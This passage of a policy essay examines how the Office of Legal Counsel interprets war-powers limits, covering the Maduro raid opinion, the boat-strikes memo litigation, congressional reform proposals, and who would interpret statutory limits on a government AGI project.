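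Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), is the most prominent skeptic. In *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, published in Executive Functions, he wrote that he knew of no episode in which anyone had used the nature, scope and duration test to deny a president the authority to use force. He added that OLC's lawyers had mentioned the test only in opinions that approved force, and had "fudged" it in various ways. His former job makes him better placed than most people to know of a refusal, though he cannot know about all the oral advice that others gave before and after him.

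Goldsmith thinks Krass's 2011 wording of the test is easy to satisfy, because a president can say that he expects no prolonged fighting or no significant risk to Americans. If that failed, the president's lawyers could rely on the 2002 opinion on Iraq, which lets a president use force to remove a threat to national interests. Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, Obama's former White House counsel, asked OLC in 2021 to withdraw that opinion, which they called "extreme" and "indefensible", but the office left it in place. Goldsmith thinks the only real constraints on presidents are political. Congress and the public have occasionally forced a president to stop, as in Lebanon and Somalia, but usually only after a disaster.

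He had made a narrower claim in June 2025, after the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. He wrote in Executive Functions that OLC's opinions did not meaningfully constrain a president who wanted to use "light-footprint" force, such as aircraft, drones and missiles. The use of ground troops was the only thing the opinions still seemed to limit. Six months later, the Trump administration asked OLC about an operation that required ground troops.

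### The opinion on seizing Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela while special operations troops seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to the United States for prosecution. The raid was over in hours. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had approved it in a 22-page opinion dated December 23, 2025, one day after officials briefed his office on the facts. WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) says the question was whether Trump could order the military to help law enforcement remove Maduro. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* examines the heavily redacted text in detail and criticizes most of its reasoning.

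Gaiser found no statute that authorized the raid and no "established, independent test" for using the military to support law enforcement abroad on the president's constitutional authority alone. To meet the national-interest test, he relied on the severity of Maduro's alleged crimes, the likelihood that Maduro would resist arrest, the danger to civilians, and the risk that agents would fail without military help.

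Gaiser then conceded several points that weakened this case. Intelligence agencies "had difficulty corroborating" reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking to the United States. Gaiser had seen no intelligence that weapons linked to Venezuela and Iran would imminently be used to attack Americans. Maduro had sent aircraft to buzz American ships, but only after the US Navy moved ships into the region. Commanders had not told OLC that Maduro's actions posed a direct or imminent threat to US forces.

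These admissions are to Gaiser's credit, since OLC's guidance asks its lawyers to address counterarguments candidly. But they did not change the result. OLC defers so heavily to presidents on what counts as an important interest that a lawyer can give up most of the factual case for an operation and still find that it passes.

The other part of the test should have been harder to meet. Gaiser acknowledged that the plan involved "boots on the ground", the type of force most likely to require Congress's approval, but said this was not decisive. He also recognized that bombing before a landing might indicate war, but thought this operation fell well short of the Libya campaign.

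Just Security objects that Gaiser combined the Haiti opinion's approval of ground troops with the Libya opinion's approval of bombing, although the first had relied on the absence of bombing and the second on the absence of ground troops. A defender could answer that OLC weighs all the factors, and that a raid lasting a few hours is less like a war than a bombing campaign lasting months. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the raid going as planned.

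Gaiser expected "significant resistance", including as many as 75 antiaircraft battery sites along the approach route. More than 150 American aircraft took part. Yet he thought it unlikely that even "the full loss of the strike force" would amount to the sustained casualties of a war in the constitutional sense. For comparison, he cited the 40,934 casualties the United States had suffered in Vietnam.

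This follows from the word "sustained". If only prolonged losses count, losses in a single night do not make an operation a war, however many people die. The loss of the whole force would surely have met Dellinger's standard of substantial casualties. Vietnam is also a strange case to measure against, because Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to avoid another war like it.

Gaiser conceded that regime change was an "inevitable" result of the operation, and under most of the earlier opinions that counted against the operation. He cited Haiti as a precedent, but in that case the UN Security Council had authorized the use of force and the recognized government had consented.

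Gaiser called the risk of a larger conflict "the most difficult part of the analysis". His office asked officials whether heavy American losses might compel the president to respond, and it considered whether Maduro's removal might cause civil unrest in Venezuela. Officials "assured" the lawyers that no contingency plan existed for either case, so Gaiser did not count these dangers against the operation.

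This has some logic, because the test concerns the operation a president anticipates. A Pentagon plan to occupy Venezuela after a failed raid would have been evidence that officials anticipated a war. But a raid is no less likely to fail because officials have not decided what to do if it does. In 2018, Engel had given the administration credit for its precautions against escalation in Syria, so officials who wanted approval had a reason to take them. The Venezuela opinion gives officials a reason not to plan for failure, or at least not to tell OLC about their plans.

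Gaiser also left much of the final judgment to Trump. KION quotes him as writing that the president "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the operation. Elsewhere he wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that it fell short of war. Just Security contrasts this with earlier opinions, in which OLC itself decided whether an operation was a war.

OLC has long asked only whether a president "could reasonably determine" that an operation serves an important national interest. Gaiser extended the same deference to whether the operation is a war, which had been the main limit on the president. If a lawyer writes only that the president could reasonably think an operation is not a war, he avoids taking a position of his own that others could test. The president can then proceed even if the lawyer believes the better answer is that Congress must vote.

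Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, criticizes Gaiser for basing his argument about the president's constitutional authority on OLC's Syria and Libya opinions, without discussing the constitutional text or any court decision on war powers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for whether they are true.

That seems too harsh as a general charge. Courts have ruled on so little in this area that OLC's lawyers have to rely heavily on other sources, and some of the earlier opinions discuss text and history. Maurer has a better point about analogies. Gaiser cited OLC opinions about FBI arrests abroad without explaining how those arrests resembled a raid with a fleet of military aircraft.

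Maurer also suggests that OLC let Trump avoid the requirements of the War Powers Resolution by finding that the raid was not a war. This confuses the constitutional question with the statutory one. The Resolution's 60-day limit depends on whether there are hostilities, not whether there is a war, and the raid ended long before the limit could matter.

### Why refusals are hard to find

OLC usually writes an opinion on the use of force when it has approved an operation. If its lawyers object, officials can withdraw the request or change the plan, and they do not need a memo to justify an operation that did not happen. Just Security describes the result as a record of "the yesses and not the nos".

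Suppose officials bring OLC ten proposed operations over several years. The lawyers approve seven in writing. They tell officials by phone that the other three would need a vote in Congress, and the president drops them. A lawyer who later searches the files will find seven approvals and no refusals. He can cite the approval of the largest operation as proof that anything smaller is lawful, then argue that a slightly larger one is too. If he approves it, his opinion becomes the largest precedent for the next lawyer.

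OLC tends to list factors without fixing a limit, which makes it easier for later opinions to depart from earlier ones. Dellinger never wrote that ground troops combined with bombing would require Congress's approval, so Gaiser could depart from the reasoning of the Haiti opinion without overruling it.

The example also shows why Goldsmith's observation does not settle whether OLC restrains presidents. OLC's files would look the same whether it had refused three operations by phone or had never refused anything. But later lawyers could not cite refusals made by phone, so those refusals would do little to slow the growth of written precedent for presidential power. OLC might therefore restrain each president it advises and still leave every successor with broader precedents.

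### The secret memo on the boat strikes

Administrations also choose which approvals the public sees. OLC posted a redacted version of the Venezuela opinion ten days after the raid. The redacted opinion is in the *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, which holds documents that OLC has mostly released at its own discretion, separately from its formal published opinions. When the Iran war began, the administration gave no comparable account of it, and in June 2026 senators asked for the legal opinions on the war. The administration has fought in court to keep the September 2025 memo on the boat strikes secret.

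The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights asked for that memo in October 2025 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in December. The Justice Department withheld all of it, citing classification, a statute that protects intelligence sources, and three legal privileges. In a brief, the U.S. government (2026) described the memo as advice on "the legal availability of potential military action", meant to help the president decide whether to use force.

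Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal district court in Manhattan, rejected much of this argument on September 30, 2026, and summarized his ruling the next month in *Opinion & Order* (2026). He held that two of the privileges, which protect internal deliberations and lawyers' advice to clients, no longer covered the memo because the government had adopted it as "working law". An agency can keep advice confidential while deciding what to do, but it may not keep a body of law secret by calling it advice. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), the judge found that the evidence "compellingly" showed the Defense Department had treated the memo as its effective law and policy on the strikes.

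Engelmayer did not order the government to release the memo, because he thought the third privilege, which protects communications with the president and his close advisers, might still cover all of it. The government could lose that protection if officials had circulated the memo more widely for purposes other than advising the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had testified that people within the Defense Department and the military had seen it. The department's general counsel replied that only "appropriately cleared people with a need to know" had done so, without saying whether those people were advising the president or carrying out his orders. Engelmayer ordered the government to give him the name and title of everyone who had seen the memo, with the dates and reasons.

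The government asked Engelmayer to reconsider. It argued that sharing the memo within the executive branch could never end the privilege, and that giving a judge the list, even privately, would violate the separation of powers. He called each argument "baseless" on October 27, and the government filed more evidence and another brief on November 10. The ACLU responded on November 20 that these submissions only confirmed that the privilege did not apply (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC*). The dispute was still unresolved then, and even if the ACLU wins, the government could try to withhold parts of the memo as classified.

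The finding about "working law" supports both sides of the argument about whether OLC restrains presidents. If the military treats an OLC memo as law, the memo's limits could bind the people who carry out strikes, and OLC can't restrain anyone unless they do. But a binding memo can contain hardly any limits. Members of Congress were allowed to read the boat strike memo in November 2025, and the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* quotes an unnamed senator who found it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". Without the text, nobody outside the government and Congress can check whether that description is fair.

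### Evidence that lawyers do restrain presidents

OLC can protect officials from prosecution, which gives it some leverage over the president. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* compares this protection to a pardon issued in advance. Officers who doubt that an order is legal will want the protection before they carry it out, so a president who needs their cooperation has a reason to keep OLC satisfied. An OLC head who was willing to refuse approval could use that need to demand changes.

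The boat strikes are a discouraging example. The same article quotes Charlie Savage's report that Trump sidelined OLC for most of 2025 and appointed someone to lead it in August, as preparations for the strikes increased. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed the order for them on August 5. American forces attacked the first boat on September 2, and OLC dated its memo September 5. OLC may well have given oral advice before the first strike, as it often does, but people had been killed by the time it finished the memo. Nineteen former OLC lawyers endorsed a 2004 statement of principles, which warned that OLC lawyers face strong pressure to act as advocates when they give advice after the fact.

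Precedent can also restrain presidents, because a lawyer who has to follow OLC's earlier opinions cannot simply give whatever answer the current president wants. This can protect a limit that OLC has already accepted, such as the 60-day limit it upheld in 1980. Trevor Morrison, the Columbia law professor who criticized Obama's handling of OLC over Libya, once worked in the office and has studied how it treats its past opinions.

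But following precedent restrains a president only as much as the precedents do. When most of the recorded answers are approvals, a lawyer who follows them will usually approve. Gaiser kept the Haiti precedent but dropped one of the facts that had made it reassuring, a change that is missed by counting how often OLC overrules itself in published opinions. A study of published opinions also cannot measure the advice that OLC gave orally or kept secret.

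The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has sometimes corrected itself in the direction of less presidential power. In January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration, it publicly disavowed a set of propositions from opinions it had issued after the September 11 attacks. It explained that it had not relied on them since 2003 and had acknowledged doubts about them several times. The disavowal is good evidence that OLC does not defend everything it has written, but weaker evidence of restraint, because it came more than five years after OLC stopped relying on the propositions. The 2002 opinion that Goldsmith and Bauer later asked OLC to withdraw also remained in place.

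Even the Venezuela opinion contains some refusals. Gaiser wrote that the evidence tying Maduro to an armed conflict was "somewhat contradictory", so the military "probably could not target him directly for a lethal strike" outside the law of armed conflict. He also said that OLC had not found the threat from Maduro sufficient to justify an attack on Venezuela itself, and that any force used to support the arrest had to be proportional. American forces captured Maduro alive. This advice may have mattered a great deal if officials had been considering killing him or mounting a larger attack, but it ruled out nothing they wanted to do if their aim was only to arrest him. The public version of the opinion does not show what options they had considered.

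The most direct evidence of restraint would be officials changing a military plan because a lawyer objected. During the Libya campaign, OLC reportedly offered Obama a practical way to stay within the 60-day limit, which was to leave the bombing to allies. That should have made Libya such a case, but he chose Koh's reading instead.

Bush's surveillance program is a better example of lawyers changing a president's plans. Goldsmith, who was running OLC at the time, wrote a review of the program's legality in May 2004. But Bush gave way only when much of the Justice Department's leadership was ready to resign, so the episode does not show that lawyers can routinely restrain presidents, or that they can do so once a war has begun. Such accounts also come from participants, who have reasons to describe their own advice as independent and influential.

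Anderson looks instead at presidents' public conduct and argues that they practice "conspicuous compliance" with the War Powers Resolution, combining generous readings of the statute with changes to the pace and scope of their operations. A president can more easily defend a legal theory that the fighting has ended if he has reduced it. Trump had called the resolution unconstitutional, but in May 2026 he claimed to have complied with it by ending hostilities. Hegseth likewise described Project Freedom, the operation to protect ships near Iran, as a temporary mission that other countries would soon take over. A short mission would fit more easily within a new 60-day period.

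Anderson gives two reasons why a president might take this trouble even though judges have never enforced the limit. A court is more likely to hear a case about an unauthorized war as the war grows longer and larger, and the executive branch could then lose the ambiguity it depends on. The president also needs Congress for money. When Anderson wrote, the administration was expected to ask for nearly $100 billion more for the war, on top of its annual defense bills. The president cannot easily veto bills like these, so members can use them to impose restrictions. A breach of the 60-day limit gives members of his own party a neutral reason to vote for those restrictions.

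This is the most persuasive argument for restraint because it assumes only that OLC's lawyers will tell the president which facts their theory depends on. They can do that without being brave or even especially independent. Anderson calls the result a "soft constraint" and does not claim that it would stop a president determined to resume a war.

It is hard to prove, though, that the legal theory shaped the operation and not the reverse. Trump ordered the April ceasefire more than three weeks before the 60-day limit, and his lawyers may have built an argument around a decision he had made for other reasons. He suspended Project Freedom on May 6, reportedly because foreign diplomats thought it might upset peace talks. Obama had handed most of the Libya campaign to NATO weeks before his lawyers argued about the limit, so the reduced American role that Koh relied on was not a concession to the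 lawyers.

The events of July partly tested Anderson's argument. Trump resumed the strikes, which would be unlikely if the law strongly constrained him, but he filed a new report, as the intermittent-hostilities argument requires. By early December the strikes were less intense than in the spring. Trump may have been trying to keep the conflict below some legal threshold, but he may also have been responding to the other pressures Anderson describes, including rising gasoline prices, strained alliances and a limited supply of expensive interceptor missiles.

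## Proposals to move the last word away from the president's lawyers

Legal advice may influence how a president fights, but during the conflicts in Libya and Iran, nobody outside the executive branch could correct the government's reading of the 60-day limit. Members of Congress and legal scholars have proposed several remedies. Some would give the president's lawyers a stricter text to interpret, and others would have someone else interpret it.

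| Proposal | Who would interpret the limit | How fast | Could the president override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "hostilities" | The president's lawyers, with less room | At once | Only by claiming that the Constitution protects the operation |
| Automatic funding cut-off | The president's lawyers and the officials who approve spending | At once | In practice, if his lawyers find that the limit does not apply |
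| Suits by the House or Senate | Three federal judges, then the Supreme Court | A hearing within 30 days of filing | Not lawfully, after a final order |
| Tribunal inside the executive branch | Nine judges | Probably weeks | Depends on whether its rulings bind him |
| Publication of legal opinions | The president's lawyers, but outsiders could answer them | Usually after the decision | He could avoid it by taking advice orally |
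| Finding by Congress | Congress | As fast as both houses can vote | Yes, by veto, unless two-thirds of each house disagree |

### Defining "hostilities"

In July 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act, which would have rewritten the War Powers Resolution. Just Security's *A Giant Step Forward for War Powers Reform* (2021) quotes its definition of hostilities, which covers "any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against United States forces". The definition would have included remote and intermittent force, whether used on land, at sea or in cyberspace. It excluded only covert action meant to have exclusively nonlethal effects.

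The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (2023), a later version of a companion bill, has a similar definition. It also counts as "United States forces" anyone who uses lethal force while working for a federal agency or under contract to one, so a president could not avoid the limit by giving an operation to the CIA.

Both bills would require Congress's authorization before a president sends forces into hostilities, except in an emergency. The House bill would let the president act before getting authorization to repel a sudden attack or a "concrete, specific, and immediate threat" of one. The president would then have 20 days to obtain it, plus up to 10 more to withdraw safely.

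This definition would have ruled out Koh's argument about Libya, because whether the Libyans could shoot back would not matter. Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers* says the intervention would undoubtedly have needed authorization.

The boat strikes would also have counted as hostilities. The administration's lawyers would probably have invoked the emergency exception by arguing that the cartels posed an immediate threat of attack. Even if that argument had worked, the time limit would have expired on September 22, 2025, twenty days after the first strike. Biden's lawyers would have had a similar problem over the Houthis, because the House bill counts self-defense as an introduction into hostilities.

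The ceasefire argument is harder to block with a definition. The shorter deadline would have helped more in the Iran war, because it would have fallen on March 20, 20 days after the first strikes, and the ceasefire did not begin until April 7. But if a truce comes before the deadline, the word "intermittent" does not specify how long a pause must last before one conflict ends and another begins.

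The House bill also helps by applying its rules where there is a "serious risk of hostilities", which it defines as a "substantial possibility" that forces will become engaged in them. American sailors blockading Iran on May 1 surely faced that risk. American troops in South Korea arguably face it too, especially because the bill disregards any belief that their presence deters an attack. Because the phrase is so broad, future lawyers would have a sensible reason to read it narrowly.

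Five years after the 2021 bill, Just Security argued that even 20 days is too long for defensive operations. It examined nearly 40 reports to Congress on hostilities that presidents had described as rescues or responses to threats, and found that 30 ended within two days. A shorter period would also make it less tempting for presidents to put troops in harm's way and then invoke self-defense, a tactic that William Barr, then deputy attorney general, proposed to George H. W. Bush before the Gulf War.

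The president's lawyers would still be the first to apply the new text, and the House bill leaves room for two arguments in the president's favor. It provides that nothing in the resolution affects the president's constitutional authority, much like the clause Scalia relied on in 1975. It also drops the current statement that the resolution gives the president no new power, so a lawyer could argue that Congress had authorized him to wage war for 20 days. Moss's Kosovo argument, that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one approves a war, would apply equally to this bill.

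### Stopping the money

Both bills would also bar spending on any military activity that lacks the required authorization. The House version exempts pay and benefits, so service members would keep receiving them even if the president broke the law.

A president who vetoes a joint resolution can now continue a war unless two-thirds of each house vote to stop him. With an automatic funding cut-off, he would need a majority in each house to continue. The 60-day limit was supposed to have the same effect, but it is directed only at the president. A funding ban would also apply to his subordinates, because the Anti-Deficiency Act makes it illegal for officials to spend more than Congress has provided for a purpose. A budget officer asked to pay for bombs on day 21 would therefore have a personal reason to want a clear answer about whether the spending was legal.

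Funding bans have worked before, such as the one that ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. They are also harder for the executive branch to call unconstitutional, since even Nixon endorsed the funding process. However, OLC's 2002 opinion on Iraq would limit the conditions Congress can attach to the money.

An official could get around the funding ban without challenging it. The ban cuts off money only when the limit applies, so a lawyer who concludes that hostilities have ended also concludes that the spending is legal. If OLC put that conclusion in writing, the budget officer would have much the same protection as the officer who ordered the strike, and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute either of them. A House bill listed on Congress.wiki would let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, sue over Anti-Deficiency Act violations, so someone outside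 the executive branch could contest the executive branch's reading of the limit.

The Iran war prompted a simpler proposal. In July 2026 Representative John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the No Funds for Illegal Wars Act, arguing that Congress had voted to end the war and now had to enforce the law (Office of Rep. John Larson, *House Democrat Unveils Bill to Cut Off Funding for Trump's Iran War*, 2026). The bill would ban spending on hostilities that violate the War Powers Resolution (U.S. House of Representatives, *No Funds for Illegal Wars*, 2026). It does not define hostilities, so it would not have settled whether they were over, as Trump claimed on May 1.

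The exceptions in Larson's bill are also wide. The ban would not apply to force used in response to an imminent attack on the United States or on "an ally or partner". The bill does not define "partner" or put a time limit on the exception. A president who said he was protecting Israel from Iran could argue that funding should continue past day 62, even if the War Powers Resolution required him to stop. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9964* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees at the end of July. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

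Like some Democrats, Bryce Poole of the conservative group Advancing American Freedom proposes a cut-off, in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Poole on the War Powers Resolution and the Iran War* (2026). He thinks the remedy has to come from legislation because courts have consistently refused to decide whether presidents violated the resolution.

### Getting a case before a judge

The House bill would try to change that refusal. *Enforcement Provisions in New National Security Reforms Packages* (Dayton and Newland 2021) identifies three obstacles the bill is meant to remove. First, the War Powers Resolution gives nobody an express right to sue, and the general statute for challenging federal agencies does not cover the president. Second, plaintiffs often lack standing, and third, lawsuits are slow.

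Under the bill, either house could vote to sue any executive branch official, including the president, for breaking the statute. That house's leaders could not prevent a floor vote. A three-judge panel in Washington would have to hear the case within 30 days, and any appeal would go directly to the Supreme Court.

Dayton and Newland expect courts to accept that a house of Congress has standing. Judges have usually turned away individual members but have been more receptive when a whole chamber authorizes a suit over an injury to its own powers. Spending money despite the cut-off would be such an injury. The executive branch would probably cite *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that one house of a state legislature could not appeal a redistricting decision on its own. Dayton and Newland answer that Virginia had given its attorney general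 the power to litigate for the state, whereas this bill would expressly give each house the power to litigate.

That answers one objection well. But Congress cannot create standing where the Constitution denies it, and a statute cannot prevent judges from finding that a dispute over the amount of fighting is unsuitable for a court to decide. The bill sets a deadline for the hearing and directs the courts to move quickly, but it sets no deadline for the ruling.

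The Iran war shows how much timing could matter. A House majority first voted against the war on June 3. If the House had sued that day, the judges would have had to hear the case by July 3. By then Trump had signed the memorandum with Iran, and the government would surely have argued that there was nothing left to stop. He resumed the strikes four days later. The Senate's reversal would at least not have ended the suit, because the House would not have needed the Senate's support.

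A chamber's leaders might also undermine a suit they opposed. Dayton and Newland note that in 2019 and 2020 the Senate passed two war powers resolutions that its majority leader, Mitch McConnell, opposed. Under the bill, a lawyer he had effectively chosen would have run any suit. They suggest letting the member who proposed the suit manage it, and choosing the three judges at random so that a partisan chief judge could not pick the panel.

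### A tribunal inside the executive branch

In a 2010 book, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed turning OLC into a "Supreme Executive Tribunal" of nine members, nominated by the president and subject to Senate confirmation. This summary comes from Trevor Morrison's review of the book, as quoted in *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman* (Wittes 2011). Wittes found the review "rather devastating".

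Ackerman (2011), in *Lost Inside the Beltway*, starts his case with OLC's staff. He writes that until Jimmy Carter's presidency, only the head of the office and one deputy were political appointees. Appointees have since taken nearly all the leading positions, and most of the other lawyers leave within two or three years. That leaves two or three senior career lawyers to defend the office's traditions against the White House.

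Ackerman also objects to how the White House makes its case to OLC. When agencies disagree, OLC asks them for written arguments, but the president's lawyers can telephone. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, worked in Clinton's White House counsel's office and recalled long calls in which she tried to change Dellinger's mind. Ackerman asks what would stop a more aggressive White House from using the same access to browbeat OLC.

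Morrison did not think the existing system needed replacing. By Ackerman's account, Morrison regarded the Bush administration's opinions approving brutal interrogations as an accident that no structure could rule out, and he trusted OLC's norms and its senior lawyers' institutional memory. He also counted OLC's published opinions and found that 13 percent gave the White House a more or less clear "no". Ackerman thinks the share would fall below 10 percent if the count included secret opinions on national security. That may be true of written opinions, but when OLC refuses, it often writes no opinion, so the real share of refusals could be higher or lower.

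In *Crisis of Presidential Legality* (2011), Ackerman cited Libya as further evidence that the structure was at fault. In his reply to Morrison, he had questioned whether Caroline Krass counted as an independent career lawyer, because she had spent two years in Obama's White House counsel's office. Yet Krass reportedly told Obama that the 60-day limit applied, and he chose another lawyer's answer. Libya therefore supports Ackerman's case, but less because OLC lacked independence than because the president could disregard its advice. He could also disregard the nine judges Ackerman proposed unless their rulings were binding.

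Binding rulings would create a constitutional problem, since the president could argue that the Constitution gives executive power to him, not to a panel of his subordinates. The judges' independence would also depend on whether he could dismiss them, and the Supreme Court has recently been more willing to let presidents remove executive officials.

A tribunal would suit questions that can wait better than urgent ones. Its nine judges could easily decide within 60 days whether a president must end hostilities, but they could hardly have heard both sides in the hour that Scalia had to advise on the evacuation of Saigon.

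### Publishing the opinions

The bill listed on Congress.wiki would also require publication of OLC's opinions on budget and appropriations law. This would probably cover an opinion like Moss's on Kosovo, which treated a spending law as approval for a war, but not the secret memo on the boat strikes.

The 2023 House bill would do more to inform Congress. It would require the president to give congressional leaders and committees all the "information and materials relied on to justify the decision" to use force, which seems to include legal memos. His reports would also have to identify the legal authority for fighting each enemy, in unclassified form, with a classified annex only where national security required it. Either house could sue if he withheld the information.

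The main objection is that lawyers need confidentiality to give candid advice. If OLC had to publish everything it wrote, its lawyers might soften their doubts, and officials might stop asking for written opinions. The concern is serious because OLC already gives much of its advice orally. Judge Engelmayer's ruling on the boat strikes memo suggests a narrower rule, under which OLC could keep its advice confidential while the president was making a decision but would have to publish any opinion that the government then treated as law. The rule would still need exceptions for classified facts, and officials would have some incentive to classify the legal reasoning too.

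Publication would not take the decision away from the president's lawyers. It would let Congress respond while the response could still affect a war.

### A finding by Congress

Congress can also decide for itself that the limit has begun to run, as it did for Lebanon in 1983. Members have drafted several such findings since the boat strikes began. In *H.J.Res. 126*, a September 2025 resolution available from Congress Docket, Congress would find that the first strikes were hostilities or a situation in which hostilities were imminent. A House resolution on Iran, available from GovInfo, dates the start of hostilities to February 28, 2026.

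Two later drafts address the administration's arguments about the ceasefire more directly. A July 2026 draft resolution in the U.S. Senate described as hostilities the use of force against Iran from February 28 to the day the resolution was introduced, which makes it hard to argue that a new war began in July. An August 2026 Senate draft would find that Trump had neither stopped using force after 60 days, as section 5(b) required, nor sought the 30-day extension.

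A congressional finding that hostilities have begun binds the president only if it becomes law, and he can veto it. Lebanon was unusual because the law containing the finding also authorized the mission, which gave Reagan a reason to sign it. Congress could try to avoid the veto by passing a statute that started the clock whenever one house made such a finding, but that would probably be unconstitutional under *Chadha*. A finding that never becomes law could still help a plaintiff, just as the June resolution on Iran could.

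### Passing any of these proposals

The veto is also an obstacle to statutory reform. Protect Democracy counts nine attempts by Congress in 2019 and 2020 to overrule the president on war powers, arms sales and national emergencies, and the president vetoed all nine. The 2021 Senate bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Security Powers Act of 2021* (2021). The House version got no further than a committee referral in 2023, according to Congress Docket's *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (2023).

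The Iran war has renewed interest in reform. In *25 Years of the Post–9/11 War Powers Presidency* (2026), Molly Nixon of the libertarian Cato Institute called for replacing the War Powers Resolution. Ruhl (2026) proposed strengthening it in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*. A more modest amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026, would change which congressional leaders receive the 48-hour report but not who interprets the limit.

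Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto. He expects a freestanding bill on the war to remain vulnerable throughout the next Congress. Opponents of the war will therefore need legislation that Trump is reluctant to veto, and probably some Republican votes. Just Security suggests that the bill granting the administration's request for extra war spending should also ban funds for further unauthorized hostilities with Iran. A new tribunal or a right to sue the president would be much harder to attach to such a bill than a funding ban.

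## Who would interpret the limits in a statute for a government AGI project

As of early December 2026, Congress had not created a government project to build AGI, and no federal statute set limits specifically for one. General laws on spending, contracting and surveillance would apply to such a project, but a rule comparable to the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit would need new legislation. Unless Congress chose another interpreter, the president's lawyers would decide what that rule meant.

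### Laws and proposals so far

The best-known proposal for a government AGI project is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its first key recommendation. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give AI supplies a top-priority rating in the system that ranks defense orders. As might be expected in half a page about competing with China, the recommendation names no overseer and sets no limit on what the government may do with the finished system, so anyone drafting the statute would have to write both provisions from scratch.

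Congress has so far legislated only for planning. Section 1535 of the annual defense policy law, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials on advanced AI. The committee must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, including AGI, by January 31, 2027. Lawfare points out that the text does not define AGI. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign as of June 30, almost three months after the statutory deadline, that the Pentagon had set it up.

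President Trump has also issued his own rules for AI in the national security agencies, in a memorandum (NSPM-11) signed on June 5, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes accountability as a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the warfighter, and it mentions no check outside that chain. A president can replace such a memorandum at any time, as Trump did with Biden's.

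A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would need the department's final approval before "public deployment". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress. The ban might well apply to a government project, but as part of the executive branch, the new department would ordinarily follow OLC's reading of the ban.

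Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor, and puts a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually codify it. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

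These promises concern how companies control their own models. An auditor might examine the training of a system that a company built for the government, but the accord does not limit what a president may then do with that system. It also does not designate anyone to settle a dispute about whether he has exceeded his authority.

### Why the question would go to OLC

If Congress wrote limits into a statute, the general counsel of the agency running the project, perhaps the Defense or Energy Department, would interpret them first. If two agencies disagreed, or if the White House wanted legal backing for a contested step, officials would ask OLC. Congress could name a different interpreter, but OLC would then probably advise the president on whether Congress had the power to do that.

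Officials would very likely classify the opinion, because it would have to describe what the system could do. The boat strikes memo was still secret, although Trump had announced the strikes himself. An AGI project would give officials better reasons for secrecy. They could publish the legal reasoning without the technical facts, but they would also decide which parts counted as technical.

OLC would depend on the project for those facts, as it depended on officials' forecasts about Syria and Venezuela. Its lawyers would be even less able to check an engineer's claim that a test overstates what a model can do. The officials supplying the facts might also be in a hurry. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its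 makers intend.

### "Any lawful use"

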